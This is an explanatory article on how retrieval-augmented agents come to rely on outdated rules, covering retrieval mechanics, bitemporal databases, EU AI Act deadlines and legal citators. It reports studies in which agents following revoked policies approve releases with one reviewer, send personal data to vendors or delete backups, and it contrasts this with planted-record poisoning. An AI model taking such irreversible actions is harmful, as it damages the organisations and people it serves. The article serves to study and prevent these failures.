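# Keeping retrieval-augmented agents aware of which sources are current and authoritative

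## How an agent comes to rely on a rule that no longer applies

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that fetches documents or stored memories and uses them to answer questions or take actions. A retailer might use one to settle refunds, and a bank might use one to decide which identity checks a new customer must pass. When a rule is replaced, the old version often stays in the agent's document collection or memory beside the new one. The agent can retrieve a stale source, meaning a genuine source that no longer applies to the case at hand, and follow it with full confidence.

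### From question to prompt

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the underlying technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, where individual facts are hard to correct. Lewis and colleagues attached an external store of text that people can inspect and replace. The basic procedure has changed little since.

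First, software cuts the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide for developers gives a default of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring passages. Next, an embedding model, a neural network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, turns every passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. When a question arrives, the software turns that into a vector too and ranks the passages by how near they lie to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

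cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Finally, the software copies the highest-ranked passages, often five or ten of them, into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer from there.

This procedure doesn't take into account a document's date or who issued it. Developers can add that information. OpenAI lets them attach attributes to each file and restrict a search to a range of dates, but someone has to fill in the attributes. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the whole store with a newer one brings a model's answers up to date, which is much of the technique's appeal. An organisation that adds its new policy but leaves the old one in place doesn't get this benefit. Even after a file is removed, OpenAI warns that a search may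 return its content for a short period.

### Thirty days or sixty

Suppose a shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, and the agent's library holds both versions of the policy, identical except for that number. A customer then asks how long she has to return an item. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses a change from 30 to 60 days to illustrate why ranking by similarity cannot separate the two versions, which are almost equally similar to the question.

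Part of the reason is that embedding models handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 questions such as "who owns over 15% of the company?" and gave each one two candidate answers that differed only in the figure. Across 13 embedding models, the correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models, including recent ones, on lengths, weights, volumes and times. In two of the most downloaded models, "2.5 seconds" was closer to "7.5 seconds" than to "3 seconds", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike. Embedding models handle small words no better. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a long sentence about grant funding, one with "may" and the other with "may very well", whose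 similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises their similarity to 0.98, so a rule and its reversal can be very close together in the index.

Better arithmetic would not solve the shop's problem, though, because the customer's question contains no number and both passages answer it equally well. Which passage applies depends on something the shop did that neither passage mentions. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) makes this point about legislation. Legally recognised acts bring a norm into force and end it, so a retrieval system cannot infer from a norm's position in a vector space that it is obsolete.

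Because the scores are so close, incidental differences in wording decide the order, and they can favour the old text. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded several agent memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. When a system returned both policies, it ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the revoked policy's more absolute wording ("must be blocked" rather than "are monitored").

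If only the old passage is retrieved, the prompt contains one clear rule and no hint of another. If both the old and new passages are retrieved, the prompt contains two contradictory rules. The text that would show which rule is current, such as a version number or a line like "replaces the policy of 2023", may be at the top of the document, in a passage that wasn't retrieved. Memory systems can leave out even more. In the pattern that Shen and colleagues describe as standard, the agent receives the text of each record but not its timestamp or status, which stay in the store. The model also can't be relied on to correct the error from its own knowledge. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that a single outdated document could make a model wrongly answer a question it had answered correctly without any document.

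### Recent, current, authoritative, relevant

People often run these four words together, and a good deal of the confusion about stale sources comes from that. A source is *recent* if someone wrote it lately. It is *current* if it applies at the time of the case. It is *authoritative* if its issuer had the standing to settle this question, for these people and on this subject. It is *relevant* if it bears on what the user asked. Similarity ranking estimates relevance and nothing else. The shop's library might hold all of the following:

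| Document | Recent | Current | Authoritative | Relevant to a question about returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's policy: 60 days | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The policy it replaced: 30 days | no | no | when issued | yes |
| Yesterday's chat message: "I think it's 90 now" | yes | no | no | yes |
| A ten-year-old rule on gift cards, never changed | no | yes | yes | no |

In law, old rules often remain in force. Brazil's constitution has stated the presumption of innocence in the same words since 1988, and a system that always ranked newer documents higher would put that clause below recent commentary on it. De Martim uses the clause to show a further difficulty, that a rule can change while its text stays the same. Between 1991 and 2019, Brazil's courts changed their view several times on whether the clause allowed a person to be imprisoned after losing a first appeal, so a reader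 with the current text could still have had the operative rule wrong.

Xu studied new documents without authority by building a test collection of company policies and adding chat messages, each a few days old and each giving a wrong figure. In one illustration, an intern writes that they heard a calibration standard will change next quarter. Xu grants that a chat message from an expert may be more reliable than a wiki page. But reliability is different from authority. The expert may well be right about the returns policy and still have no power to change it to 90 days.

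Recency is the easiest of the four properties to record, since nearly every file has a date, but it is a weak indicator of whether a source is still current. Ahmed and colleagues point out that publication date and applicability are different kinds of metadata, because knowing when someone wrote a recommendation is not enough to know when it stopped applying.

### The ways a rule can end

*Supersession* is the replacement of a source, in whole or in part, by a later one. For example, the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision overruled the Court's own *Chevron* doctrine, ending four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The later source may name the one it replaces, which lawyers call express repeal. It may also contradict the earlier source without naming it, in which case someone has to notice the conflict.

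*Revocation* happens when a source stops being in force, whether or not another source replaces it. If the shop stops accepting returns and withdraws its policy without issuing a new one, a search for the latest version will return the withdrawn policy.

A *partial amendment* changes part of a source and leaves the rest in force. Legislatures usually draft amendments with only the new wording. For example, Article 6 of Brazil's constitution lists social rights, and amendments added housing in 2000, food in 2010, transport in 2015 and a basic income in 2021. To learn whether the list included housing in 1999, a reader must apply the amendments in order, only up to that year. An agent that retrieves today's text will wrongly answer yes. A single status label for a whole document is also misleading after a partial amendment, since most of the statute may still be in force.

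A rule *expires* on a date set in advance or when a condition set in advance is met. This requires no later act, so no later document records it. Authorities can also suspend a rule temporarily and let it take effect again.

The *effective date* is the date from which a rule applies, and it is often later than the publication date. If the shop publishes the 60-day policy on 1 March for purchases from 1 April, a customer who buys on 20 March still has 30 days, so the newest document in the library is the wrong one for her case. Staff may also enter a change into the library late. For this reason, database designers record valid time, the period when a rule applies, separately from transaction time, the period when the database held the rule as its current record.

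### Why an agent raises the stakes

When a chatbot quotes an old rule, the person reading it may know better, but that is a weak safeguard. In March 2026, after a run of outages on its shopping site, Amazon itself stated that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The extent of AI's role in the wider pattern of outages is disputed. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of them and blames its own systems for letting one engineer's error spread. Fortune (2026), relying on the *Financial Times*, reported that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting for which the document was written.

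An agent can act on a stale rule itself, as well as advise an engineer who then acts on it. In scenarios from Shen and colleagues, the stale rule permits an agent to approve a software release with one reviewer, send personal data to outside vendors, or delete every backup when it suspects a break-in. An agent that follows the last rule will have deleted the backups before anyone reads the log.

Agents also record their own decisions. When a decision relies on a revoked rule, the store still treats the new record as ordinary and current. Marking the original rule as revoked no longer helps, because the recorded decision isn't marked. How often this happens depends on how the application saves its notes. Shen and colleagues found that only 22 of 358 unsafe decisions survived as current records when saved through one memory system's normal intake process, compared with all 356 that were written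 in directly.

The error then repeats, because a retrieval system given the same question over an unchanged library will tend to return the same passage for every customer. A second agent is a poor check if it reads from the same library. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues asked a reviewing agent a reworded question about what the policy required, and it nearly always chose the same unsafe action as the first agent.

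Applying an outdated rule is a failure even when the rule is stricter than the current one, at least in regulated work. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial system in which an agent could not reliably tell whether a provision on identity checks was current, superseded or meant for another product. Applying a superseded provision counted as a control failure under SOC 2, a standard for auditing a firm's internal controls, even when it meant more checks on a customer than necessary.

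### Stale is different from planted

Much of the security research on retrieval concerns planted sources, which are texts that an attacker writes into a library or an agent's memory to steer the agent. The natural defence is to check each record's origin, or provenance. For instance, the system might require a cryptographic signature on every record when it is written, and refuse any record that lacks one.

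A stale source correctly passes a check of its origin, because that origin is genuine. The organisation did write the 30-day policy and intended it to apply. Shen and colleagues compared their case with six families of attack. In all six, an attacker writes the record, so the defence has to establish where it came from. In their case, a legitimate user wrote the record and nobody has added anything since, so the defence has to establish whether the record is still valid when the agent reads it. Ahmed and colleagues call the resulting failure poisoning, although the evidence was correct until conditions changed and nobody tampered with it. Neither kind of check can replace the other, because a signature check would accept the outdated 30-day policy and any recency check would accept a forged notice dated this morning.

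### Four views of the remedy

Four fields offer ways to keep an agent from relying on the 30-day policy. Database designers record the period for which each rule applies. Legal publishers maintain citators, indexes that show how later authorities have treated an earlier one, and they label decisions that a higher court has overruled. Records managers take superseded documents out of use and keep copies of some as evidence. Retrieval researchers rank newer sources higher and let the model judge the rest. They disagree about whether dates alone are enough, how far people, fixed rules or models can be trusted to recognise that a source has been superseded, and whether superseded text should reach the agent. An agent's designer must still decide which source prevails when two that are in force conflict, what the agent should store about a source's status, and when it should check again or hand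 the case to a person.

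## The database view, which records when a rule applies and when that was known

Whether a document is current can change without anyone editing it. The shop's 60-day returns policy, published on 1 March for purchases from 1 April, becomes current at midnight on 31 March. If the library labels documents "current" or "superseded", someone has to change the labels on the old and new policies at that moment, and the agent works from wrong labels until they do. Storing the period during which each policy applies avoids these updates, because software can find the right policy by comparing the customer's purchase date with the stored periods.

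That comparison does not depend on wording, so it works even though an embedding model can hardly distinguish the two policies. It gives the same answer every time. It also works for any purchase date, including last November or next summer.

Storing only the period when a rule applies is enough to answer the customer, but not to explain in June why the agent told her 30 days. That explanation depends on what the database contained when the agent looked, so the full database view stores both when a rule applies and when that was known.

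### A promotion recorded two weeks late

By the mid-1980s, researchers had proposed many ways of adding dates to database records, under names such as physical, logical, registration, effective and event time. *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) replaced these with two terms that the field still uses. *Valid time* is when a fact is true in the real world, and *transaction time* is when the fact is recorded in the database.

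Snodgrass and Ahn distinguish four kinds of database by which times each one records. Their running example is a list of university staff. Merrie, an associate professor, became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the database recorded this only on 15 December. Two questions asked at the end of that December show how the four kinds differ.

| Kind of database | Times it keeps | What was Merrie's rank on 5 December? | What did the database contain on 10 December? |
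|---|---|---|---|
| Static | neither | no answer | no answer |
| Static rollback | transaction time | associate, which is wrong | associate |
| Historical | valid time | full professor | no answer |
| Temporal | both | full professor | associate |

A static database holds only the present state, and each update overwrites the previous one. A static rollback database keeps every past state but doesn't let anyone correct them. A historical database holds the best current account of the past but keeps no record of the errors it has corrected. Only a temporal database can show both that Merrie was a full professor on 5 December and that anyone who looked her up on 10 December would have seen a different rank.

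Snodgrass and Ahn also allow for *user-defined time*, a date that the software stores without interpreting. They need it for a table of promotion letters. Merrie's promotion took effect on 1 December, somebody signed the letter on 11 December, and the database recorded it on 15 December. With all three dates, a reader can distinguish the university's ten-day delay from the four days that data entry added.

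Law was an early application. Snodgrass and Ahn cite LEGOL 2.0, a language from around 1980 that was designed for writing complex rules, such as those in legislation, and attached a start and end time to every record. In 2026, de Martim set out four requirements for legal retrieval, including "bitemporal correctness", which means separating valid time from transaction time.

*Proposed Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Clifford and colleagues, 1993), a draft glossary, defined transaction time as the time when the database stores a fact. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) redefined it as the period during which the fact is current in the database. The added end point lets users look up what the database held on a given day. People usually supply valid times and can revise them, while the software supplies transaction times, which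 can't extend into the future or be changed later. A table with exactly one time of each kind is *bitemporal*. The 1998 glossary also dropped the name "historical" for tables with valid time, partly because such tables may contain facts that someone expects to hold in the future.

### The query

Designers usually store a period as a half-open interval, written [start, end), which includes the start and excludes the end. The 30-day policy then ends on 1 April and the 60-day policy starts on 1 April, so every purchase falls under exactly one of them. Neighbouring records fit together without special cases, according to the wiki for PostgreSQL, a widely used free database. If the intervals included both end points, a purchase on 1 April would match both policies. Ending the old policy on 31 March instead could leave most of that day uncovered if the data include times, because software may read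 "31 March" as the first instant of the day.

A query needs two dates. Call v the date of the event that the rule governs, and t the date whose state of the database the user wants to see. The query returns every record for which

valid start ≤ v < valid end, and transaction start ≤ t < transaction end.

For an ordinary customer, the agent must set t to the present and v to the day of the purchase, not the day of the question. If the customer who bought on 20 March writes in on 5 April, the 30-day return period still applies to her. Similarity search still finds the passages about returns, and the date condition removes those that do not apply to her purchase.

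In 1985, Snodgrass and Ahn knew of nothing published on implementing databases with valid time. The 2011 edition of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, added both times under the names *application time* and *system time*. A designer declares that two columns form a period. For system time, the software fills in the columns, and a query can retrieve the table as it stood at an earlier moment. For application time, people enter the dates, and the PostgreSQL wiki recommends constraints to catch their mistakes. One constraint in the standard forbids overlapping periods for the same item, so the database would reject a second returns policy covering dates that already have one. Products differ in how much of the standard they support, and PostgreSQL's work on it is continuing, according to the wiki.

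### A deadline that moved six days before it arrived

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including those in its Annex III, such as software for screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council (the member states' governments) approved the text on 29 June, and both institutions signed it on 8 July. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, lists 24 July as the publication date. The amendment entered into force on the third day after publication, which the law firm Cooley calculates as 27 July, six days before the duties would have applied.

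Suppose that a bank keeps a bitemporal database of its legal duties, and that an editor enters each act on the day when the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, publishes it. The database then contains two records about the listed systems:

| Record | Rule | Valid from | Valid until | In the database from | In the database until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | High-risk duties apply to listed systems | 2 August 2026 | open | 12 July 2024 | 24 July 2026 |
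| Replacement | High-risk duties apply to listed systems | 2 December 2027 | open | 24 July 2026 | open |

The editor can enter the replacement three days before the amendment takes effect, because valid time can be in the future and the text is final by then.

The bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants and asks its agent whether the duties will bind the bank on 1 September 2026. If it asks on 30 June, v is 1 September and t is 30 June. Only the original record meets both conditions, so the answer is yes.

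If the bank asks again on 15 September, v stays the same and t changes. The original record is no longer in the current state of the database, and the replacement's valid period has not begun, so the query returns nothing. This is correct because the duties do not apply, but an agent may treat the empty result as a failed search, fall back on similarity, and retrieve the 2024 text with its old deadline. A safer design also returns the next valid period, which shows that the duties start on 2 December 2027.

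Suppose the agent advised the bank on 30 June to hire consultants at once to meet the August deadline, and an auditor reviews this advice in November. The auditor needs both answers for the same v. With t set to 30 June, the query shows that the advice matched the law as the database then held it. With t set to November, it shows that the deadline has since moved, so any rush after 24 July needs another justification. If the editor had overwritten the old date, the June advice would look like a mistake.

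The two records still leave out changes that are expected but not yet law. On 30 June, the Parliament and the Council had already approved the postponement, and anyone following the matter expected it. Leaseurope, the trade federation of European leasing companies, announced the new dates before the amendment was published. A good adviser would have told the bank that the August deadline was still the law but was about to change. A designer who wants such warnings has to store pending changes separately, and an auditor who wants to judge the quality of the advice, as well as its legal accuracy, has to check those too.

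### In force but not yet applicable

On 30 June 2026, the AI Act had been in force for almost two years, but its high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone. *Entry into force* makes an act part of the legal order. From then on, legislators can amend it, and time limits counted from that date begin to run. For example, the European Commission's power to adopt certain supplementary rules under the Act lasts for five years from 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force. *Applicability* determines whose conduct the act governs, and from when. Legislators separate the two to give people time to prepare, but in this case the preparation fell behind. The Omnibus cites the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies meant to assess compliance.

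A database with a single "effective date" field can't distinguish when a law enters into force from when it applies. If the editor enters 1 August 2024, the agent will apply the high-risk duties two years early. If the editor enters the later date instead, the agent may tell a user that the AI Act doesn't exist yet. De Martim notes that the European Legislation Identifier, a standard for describing laws in machine-readable form, treats entry into force and applicability as different properties. He wants a retrieval system to answer separately how a text read on a given date, whether it was in force then, and whether it applied to events on that date.

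Dates should also be recorded for each provision, since a single act can have many of them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, but its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026. High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Whether a provision applies can also depend on the facts of the case. If a firm put a high-risk system on the market before the duties start to apply, the Act generally covers that system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A query on dates can therefore narrow the list of provisions, but their conditions still have to be checked.

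Rules can also apply retroactively. Snodgrass and Ahn describe a pay rise that takes effect on 1 August 1983 but enters the database only on 1 December. A payroll agent that pays the old salary in September acts correctly on the information available, but the employer still owes the difference. In a bitemporal record, the valid period starts before the transaction period. This happens both when a legislature makes a rule retroactive and when an editor records a rule late. To distinguish the two, the record also needs the date on which the authority acted, such as the date Merrie's letter was signed.

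### Changing a rule and correcting a record

The entry for Merrie's colleague Tom needed a different kind of update. On 1 December 1982, the database recorded that he would join on 5 December as a full professor. On 7 December, somebody noticed that he was an associate professor and corrected the entry. Because Merrie's rank changed, her update keeps "associate" as true until 1 December and adds "full" from that date. Tom's rank never changed, so his update replaces the wrong rank for the whole of its valid period.

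Legal databases need this distinction because the text an agent can most easily use is often a record of the law, not the law itself. The European Union's EUR-Lex publishes consolidated versions, in which editors merge an act with its later amendments. The consolidated version of *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1485* (2024), on sanctions connected with Russia, opens with a notice that the text is a documentation tool with no legal effect and that only the versions in the Official Journal are authentic. If an editor merges an amendment wrongly, the law stays the same, and fixing the error is a correction like Tom's. Official texts also contain mistakes, and the publisher's corrections (corrigenda) are among the cases where de Martim wants the two times kept separate.

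A rule can likewise end in two ways. A *repeal* normally ends the rule only for the future. The Omnibus has a clause of this type, which lets the Parliament or the Council revoke the Commission's power to adopt supplementary rules. The power ends on the day after publication or later, and rules the Commission has already put into force stay valid. An *annulment* normally applies from the beginning, as though the rule had never existed. In April 2014, the EU's Court of Justice declared the Data Retention Directive of 2006 invalid and did not limit the ruling's effect in time, so the invalidity reached back to the day the directive entered into force.

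The shop can serve to compare all of these, with a court added for the last one:

| Event | What happens to the old record's valid period | Answer given afterwards for an earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| The shop replaces 30 days with 60 from 1 April | It ends on 1 April | 30 days applied in March |
| A clerk typed 90 days instead of 60 and fixes it | The 60-day record takes it over entirely | It was 60 days all along |
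| The shop withdraws its policy from 1 June | It ends on 1 June | The policy applied until then |
| A court annuls the policy | It disappears, with no successor | The policy never applied |

In every row, the old record keeps its transaction period. An investigator can still set t to 2012 and find that a telephone company's database listed the Data Retention Directive as binding law, even though the directive is now known to have had no force that year.

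But the periods alone do not show what kind of event took place. Whether a policy was annulled or a clerk entered it by mistake, the records show a valid period that disappears on a certain day. The AI Act records would look the same if the deadline had always been December 2027 and the editor had typed it wrongly in 2024. An auditor needs to know whether the law changed or the bank's own database was wrong for two years. De Martim therefore connects every version to the legal events that opened and closed its period. Attaching Regulation 2026/1744 to the replacement record shows that the law changed.

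### What an open end date means

Most rules in force have no known last day, but the query condition needs an end value. In *On the Semantics of “Now” in Databases*, Clifford, Dyreson and colleagues list stand-ins that designers have used, including "now", "until-changed" and the infinity sign. Other designers enter a distant date such as 31 December 9999. Snodgrass and Ahn write ∞ beside Merrie's professorship, clearly without meaning that she will hold it for ever.

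An open end date is intended to mean "until further notice". Finger and McBrien's *On the Semantics of `Current-Time' In Temporal Databases* illustrates this with a table of salaries, where an end of "now" means that a salary stays fixed until somebody makes a specific change. The notation can hide this meaning. *UNTIL_CLOSED and UNTIL_CHANGED* (2022), a documentation page for Teradata's commercial database, describes special end values that can represent a duration that is indefinite, lasts forever, or has an unknown end. A constitutional clause that its drafters declared unamendable could therefore have the same end value as a car-park rule that nobody has looked at since 2019. An agent that reads "valid until 9999" in a record may well tell a customer that the rule is permanent.

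If v is today or earlier, an open end means that the database has no record of the rule ending, which is good evidence that the rule applied at v if the editors are prompt. If v is in the future, relying on the open end means predicting that the rule will not change before then. The bank asked on 30 June about 1 September, and that prediction proved wrong within four weeks. A better answer would have been that the duties would apply on 1 September unless the law changed before then.

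Finger and McBrien also found that "now" can change while a program is running. In one of their examples, a program reads a payment of $10 dated today, multiplies it by five, and writes the result back under today's date. If midnight passes between the reading and the writing, the $10 remains on the first day and $50 appears on the second. They conclude that software should fix the value of "now" once for each transaction. An agent whose task runs for several hours has the same problem over a longer period, since it could check a customer's eligibility under one policy and calculate the refund under the next. Fixing v and t at the start of the task prevents this, although an agent on a very long task may then need to look up the policy again before it acts.

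### Missing dates, late dates and silent repeals

The most obvious objection is the labour. Software supplies the transaction time, but people have to supply the valid time, and Snodgrass and Ahn summarise earlier authors who had concluded that a database cannot guarantee that such dates are right. Finding the dates can take legal skill. The Omnibus moves the deadline for listed systems by replacing point (c) in the third paragraph of the AI Act's Article 113. The old point (c) set a deadline of 2 August 2027 for other systems, those built into regulated products. The old deadline for listed systems, 2 August 2026, came from the general rule in the preceding paragraph, which the amendment leaves unchanged. Someone who compared only the old and new wording of point (c) would therefore not see the date that changed for the bank.

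Official publishers already record many of the dates for legislation, and databases can import them. For a company's own rules, the person who issues a policy knows when it takes effect, and the publishing form can require a start date. Dates are harder to get for wiki pages, meeting notes and chat messages, which often have no formal issuer and no set period of validity. A date filter must either discard all undated material or let it all through. Designers can at least make the agent treat this material as background that cannot override a dated rule.

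Late entry is harder to answer. For two weeks in December 1982, the staff database gave Merrie's old rank to everyone who asked, and nothing in it distinguished that answer from a correct one. Keeping two times would not have prevented this. It does make the damage traceable. Write R(v, t) for the set of records that the query returns. A decision made at time t about an event on date v needs review whenever

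R(v, t) ≠ R(v, now).

If the agent logs v and t with each decision, software can rerun the log after every update and list the decisions whose basis has changed. A rerun on 24 July 2026 would have listed the advice to hire consultants. If the database overwrites old records, R(v, t) is lost and the comparison is impossible. Even with those records, a rerun finds mistakes only after the agent has acted, which helps much less with a deleted backup than with a refund. Before an irreversible action, the agent depends on someone having recently compared the database with its sources, and neither v nor t records when that last happened.

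A new statute may implicitly repeal an old one by contradicting it without naming it. No authority then publishes an end date, so the old record stays open. De Martim argues that a retrieval system should not silently infer such a repeal. It should wait until an authority recognises the repeal, or mark the conflict for a person to interpret. Once an authority recognises the repeal, a bitemporal database can backdate it. If a court holds in 2026 that a 2020 statute displaced a 2010 rule, the rule's valid period ends in 2020, and the corrected record enters the database in 2026.

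Official editors sometimes supply the date themselves. Metadata for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024), which sets emergency procedures for approving products, list its Article 1 as "implicitly repealed" by another regulation on 7 January 2026. The regulation had entered into force in November 2024 and was to apply from 29 May 2026, so by these dates Article 1 was in force for thirteen months but never applied. A system that stored only one date for the regulation would be wrong about the article's status at some point, whichever date that was.

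Until someone recognises a silent repeal, though, the database will return the old rule as valid. How reliably people or models notice such conflicts has to be measured empirically, whatever schema is used. Lawyers may also disagree about when, or whether, the later statute displaced the earlier one. In that case no single end date is correct, and an editor who enters one is deciding a legal question. It is more honest to leave the end date open and note the dispute.

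## The legal citator's view, which labels each authority with what later ones did to it

An editor usually enters an end date for a rule because of a later document, such as an amending regulation, a court judgment or a new company policy. A legal citator keeps the link to that later document and labels its effect on the earlier one.

The case for keeping such links is strongest where court decisions are a source of law, as in the United States. The text and date of a decision stay the same, but its standing depends on what other courts do afterwards. They may follow it, confine it to unusual facts, doubt it in passing, or overrule it. *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993), a history of American citators, quotes Samuel Linn, who explained when he published an index of Pennsylvania cases in 1857 that "no case can refer to future cases which then have no existence." A decision's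 citations lead back to older sources, so a reader who wants to know how later courts treated it has to look outside the document.

End dates are not enough, because courts often weaken a decision without ending it. The Supreme Court justice Joseph Story remarked in 1819 that a later court might leave a decision "shaken", or reject it on a single point. Such a decision has no end date to enter in a database, but a lawyer who relies on it should know that it has been weakened.

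### From gummed stickers to coloured flags

Ogden traces the first American index of this kind to a defeat in court. Simon Greenleaf, the only lawyer in Gray, Maine, relied on an English decision that seemed to settle his case. The court declared it worthless because a later decision had overruled it. In 1821 Greenleaf published a list of about 600 cases that courts had overruled, doubted or limited, with blank pages bound in for additions. Lawyers could also "note up" their own law reports, writing each new decision in the margin beside the older ones it affected. By 1895 nobody could keep this up for the whole country. According to one study from that time, a lawyer would have needed to read 200 pages a day, 300 days a year.

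Frank Shepard, a law-book salesman in Chicago, sold the margin notes ready-made. His company traditionally dates its start to 1873, although Ogden found evidence for 1875. He printed lists on gummed paper, giving the volume and page of every later case that cited an earlier one, and an office boy cut out each list and pasted it beside the earlier case. Anyone who opened the earlier case could see that later cases had cited it, but not whether they had approved or rejected it. In 1892, two lawyers in Dublin, Texas, A.C. King and H.B. Leonard, offered lists with a letter showing how the later case treated the earlier one and a small number showing the point of law. By 1903, Shepard's company had added both features and replaced the stickers with bound volumes.

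*Shepard's* went online in the Westlaw database in 1980 and in LEXIS, Westlaw's competitor, a few years later. Westlaw introduced its own citator, KeyCite, in the 1990s. LexisNexis, which now publishes *Shepard's*, replaced the letters with coloured symbols in 1999.

### What an entry contains

A citator is a table that links each earlier authority to the later ones that cite it. A full entry also gives the type of treatment, the point of law concerned, and the court that gave the later ruling. Melville Bigelow's printed index of 1873, for example, records that a Massachusetts court "denied" *Palmer v. Stephens*, a New York decision of 1845. Readers needed the court's name because the ruling was a serious warning to a lawyer in Boston but changed nothing in New York, where Massachusetts courts have no power over the law. Bigelow left out the point of law, so a reader had to look up the Massachusetts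 ruling to find out what the court had rejected.

Citators separate a decision's *history* from its *treatment*, as Purdue Global's *Guide to Westlaw Campus Research* explains. History is the path of one dispute through the courts. On appeal, a higher court may affirm the decision, reverse it, or vacate it (cancel the judgment, often sending the case back for a new one). Treatment is what courts do with the decision in other disputes. They may follow it, distinguish it (find that the new facts are too different for it to govern), question it, or overrule it. Overruling a decision changes the rule for later cases but, unlike a reversal, normally leaves the original parties with the result they had.

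An agent's records need the same distinction. Suppose the shop's agent refuses a refund on day 35 and a manager reverses the refusal as a favour to a loyal customer. The reversal is part of that one case's history, and the 30-day policy still applies to everyone else. If the agent stores the manager's decision as though it had overruled the policy, the next customer on day 35 will get a refund too.

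### What the colours mean and who assigns them

| Signal | *Shepard's* | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| Red | A court has reversed or overruled the case, at least in part | The case is no longer good law on at least one point |
| Orange | A later opinion questions whether the case is still valid | No equivalent flag |
| Yellow | Courts have limited, criticised or distinguished the case | The case has some negative history, but no court has reversed or overruled it |

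According to LexisNexis, lawyer-editors at *Shepard's* read the later opinion and choose a phrase such as "overruled by" or "criticized by". Each phrase has a fixed colour, so the editors exercise legal judgment when they choose the phrase. Kirschenfeld (2016) explains in *Yellow Flag Fever* that KeyCite takes its phrases from the language of the later case. An earlier researcher had assumed that software selects them, but Kirschenfeld could not confirm this.

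The colour also depends on the standing of the source of the criticism. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases* assigns red when a court overrules a case, but orange when a court only reports that another decision has overruled it. The signal is a neutral blue if the criticism comes from a concurring opinion, which gives one judge's separate reasons, or if the overruling case has itself become doubtful. A company could label its own documents in the same way. An official notice withdrawing the returns policy would produce a red label, while an intern's message that the policy has changed would produce a neutral one at most.

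Some labels warn of changes that have not happened yet. *Shepard's* shows a yellow signal while the Supreme Court is considering whether to hear an appeal, and editors replace the label's wording once the Court decides. *About KeyCite Status Flags*, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, lists proposed legislation among the reasons for a yellow flag on a statute. A similar flag on the AI Act's August deadline would have given the bank the warning its database lacked.

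Yellow signals are common, and most give little reason to doubt a case. A later court can trigger one just by remarking that its own facts are different. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026), a comparison by one of the two competitors, took 1,000 cases from a search on the admissibility of evidence. *Shepard's* had a red signal on 2.6% of them, orange on 0.8% and yellow on 23.2%. KeyCite had red on 2.4% and yellow on 20.3%. An agent that discarded every case with a red, orange or yellow *Shepard's* signal would lose more than a quarter of these results, the great majority of them still good law.

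### Good law for whom, and on which point

Whether a case is "good law" doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer, because one decision can settle several points and a later court may reject only one of them. For years KeyCite used the same red flag whether a later opinion reversed a decision completely or struck down half and upheld the rest. The legal news site Above the Law complained that this caused unnecessary panic and forced lawyers to read the case just to learn that the damage was limited. Westlaw has since added a red-striped flag for partial overruling. According to Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law*, the flag links to the language about the affected point. *Shepard's* attaches separate signals to headnotes, the short summaries of each legal issue in a decision.

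The answer also depends on the court. In the American system, as Kirschenfeld outlines it, a state's courts can be bound by their own state's precedents but may find another state's merely persuasive. A federal trial court must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for its region, called a circuit, but it can disagree with the other circuits. A single colour cannot show these differences. Under the *Shepard's* definition of "criticized by", the criticising court may have no authority to affect the case's value as precedent. Westlaw's separate Canadian version partly accounts for the court. According to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite flags and icons for cases*, one reason for a red flag there is that a court in the same jurisdiction, or the Supreme Court of Canada, has declined to follow the decision.

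The status of an authority is therefore better written as a function of four things,

status(d, p, c, t),

where d is the decision, p the point of law, c the court that will hear the argument and t the date. To work it out, a lawyer takes the entries for decision d that concern point p and are dated no later than t, and gives decisive weight to those from courts that bind c. Rulings from other courts help to predict what c might do. The colour beside a case's name summarises all the points and all the courts at once. For the shop, c might be a country, since a notice from the German branch can change the returns policy for German customers and nobody else.

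### What *Loper Bright* did to *Chevron*

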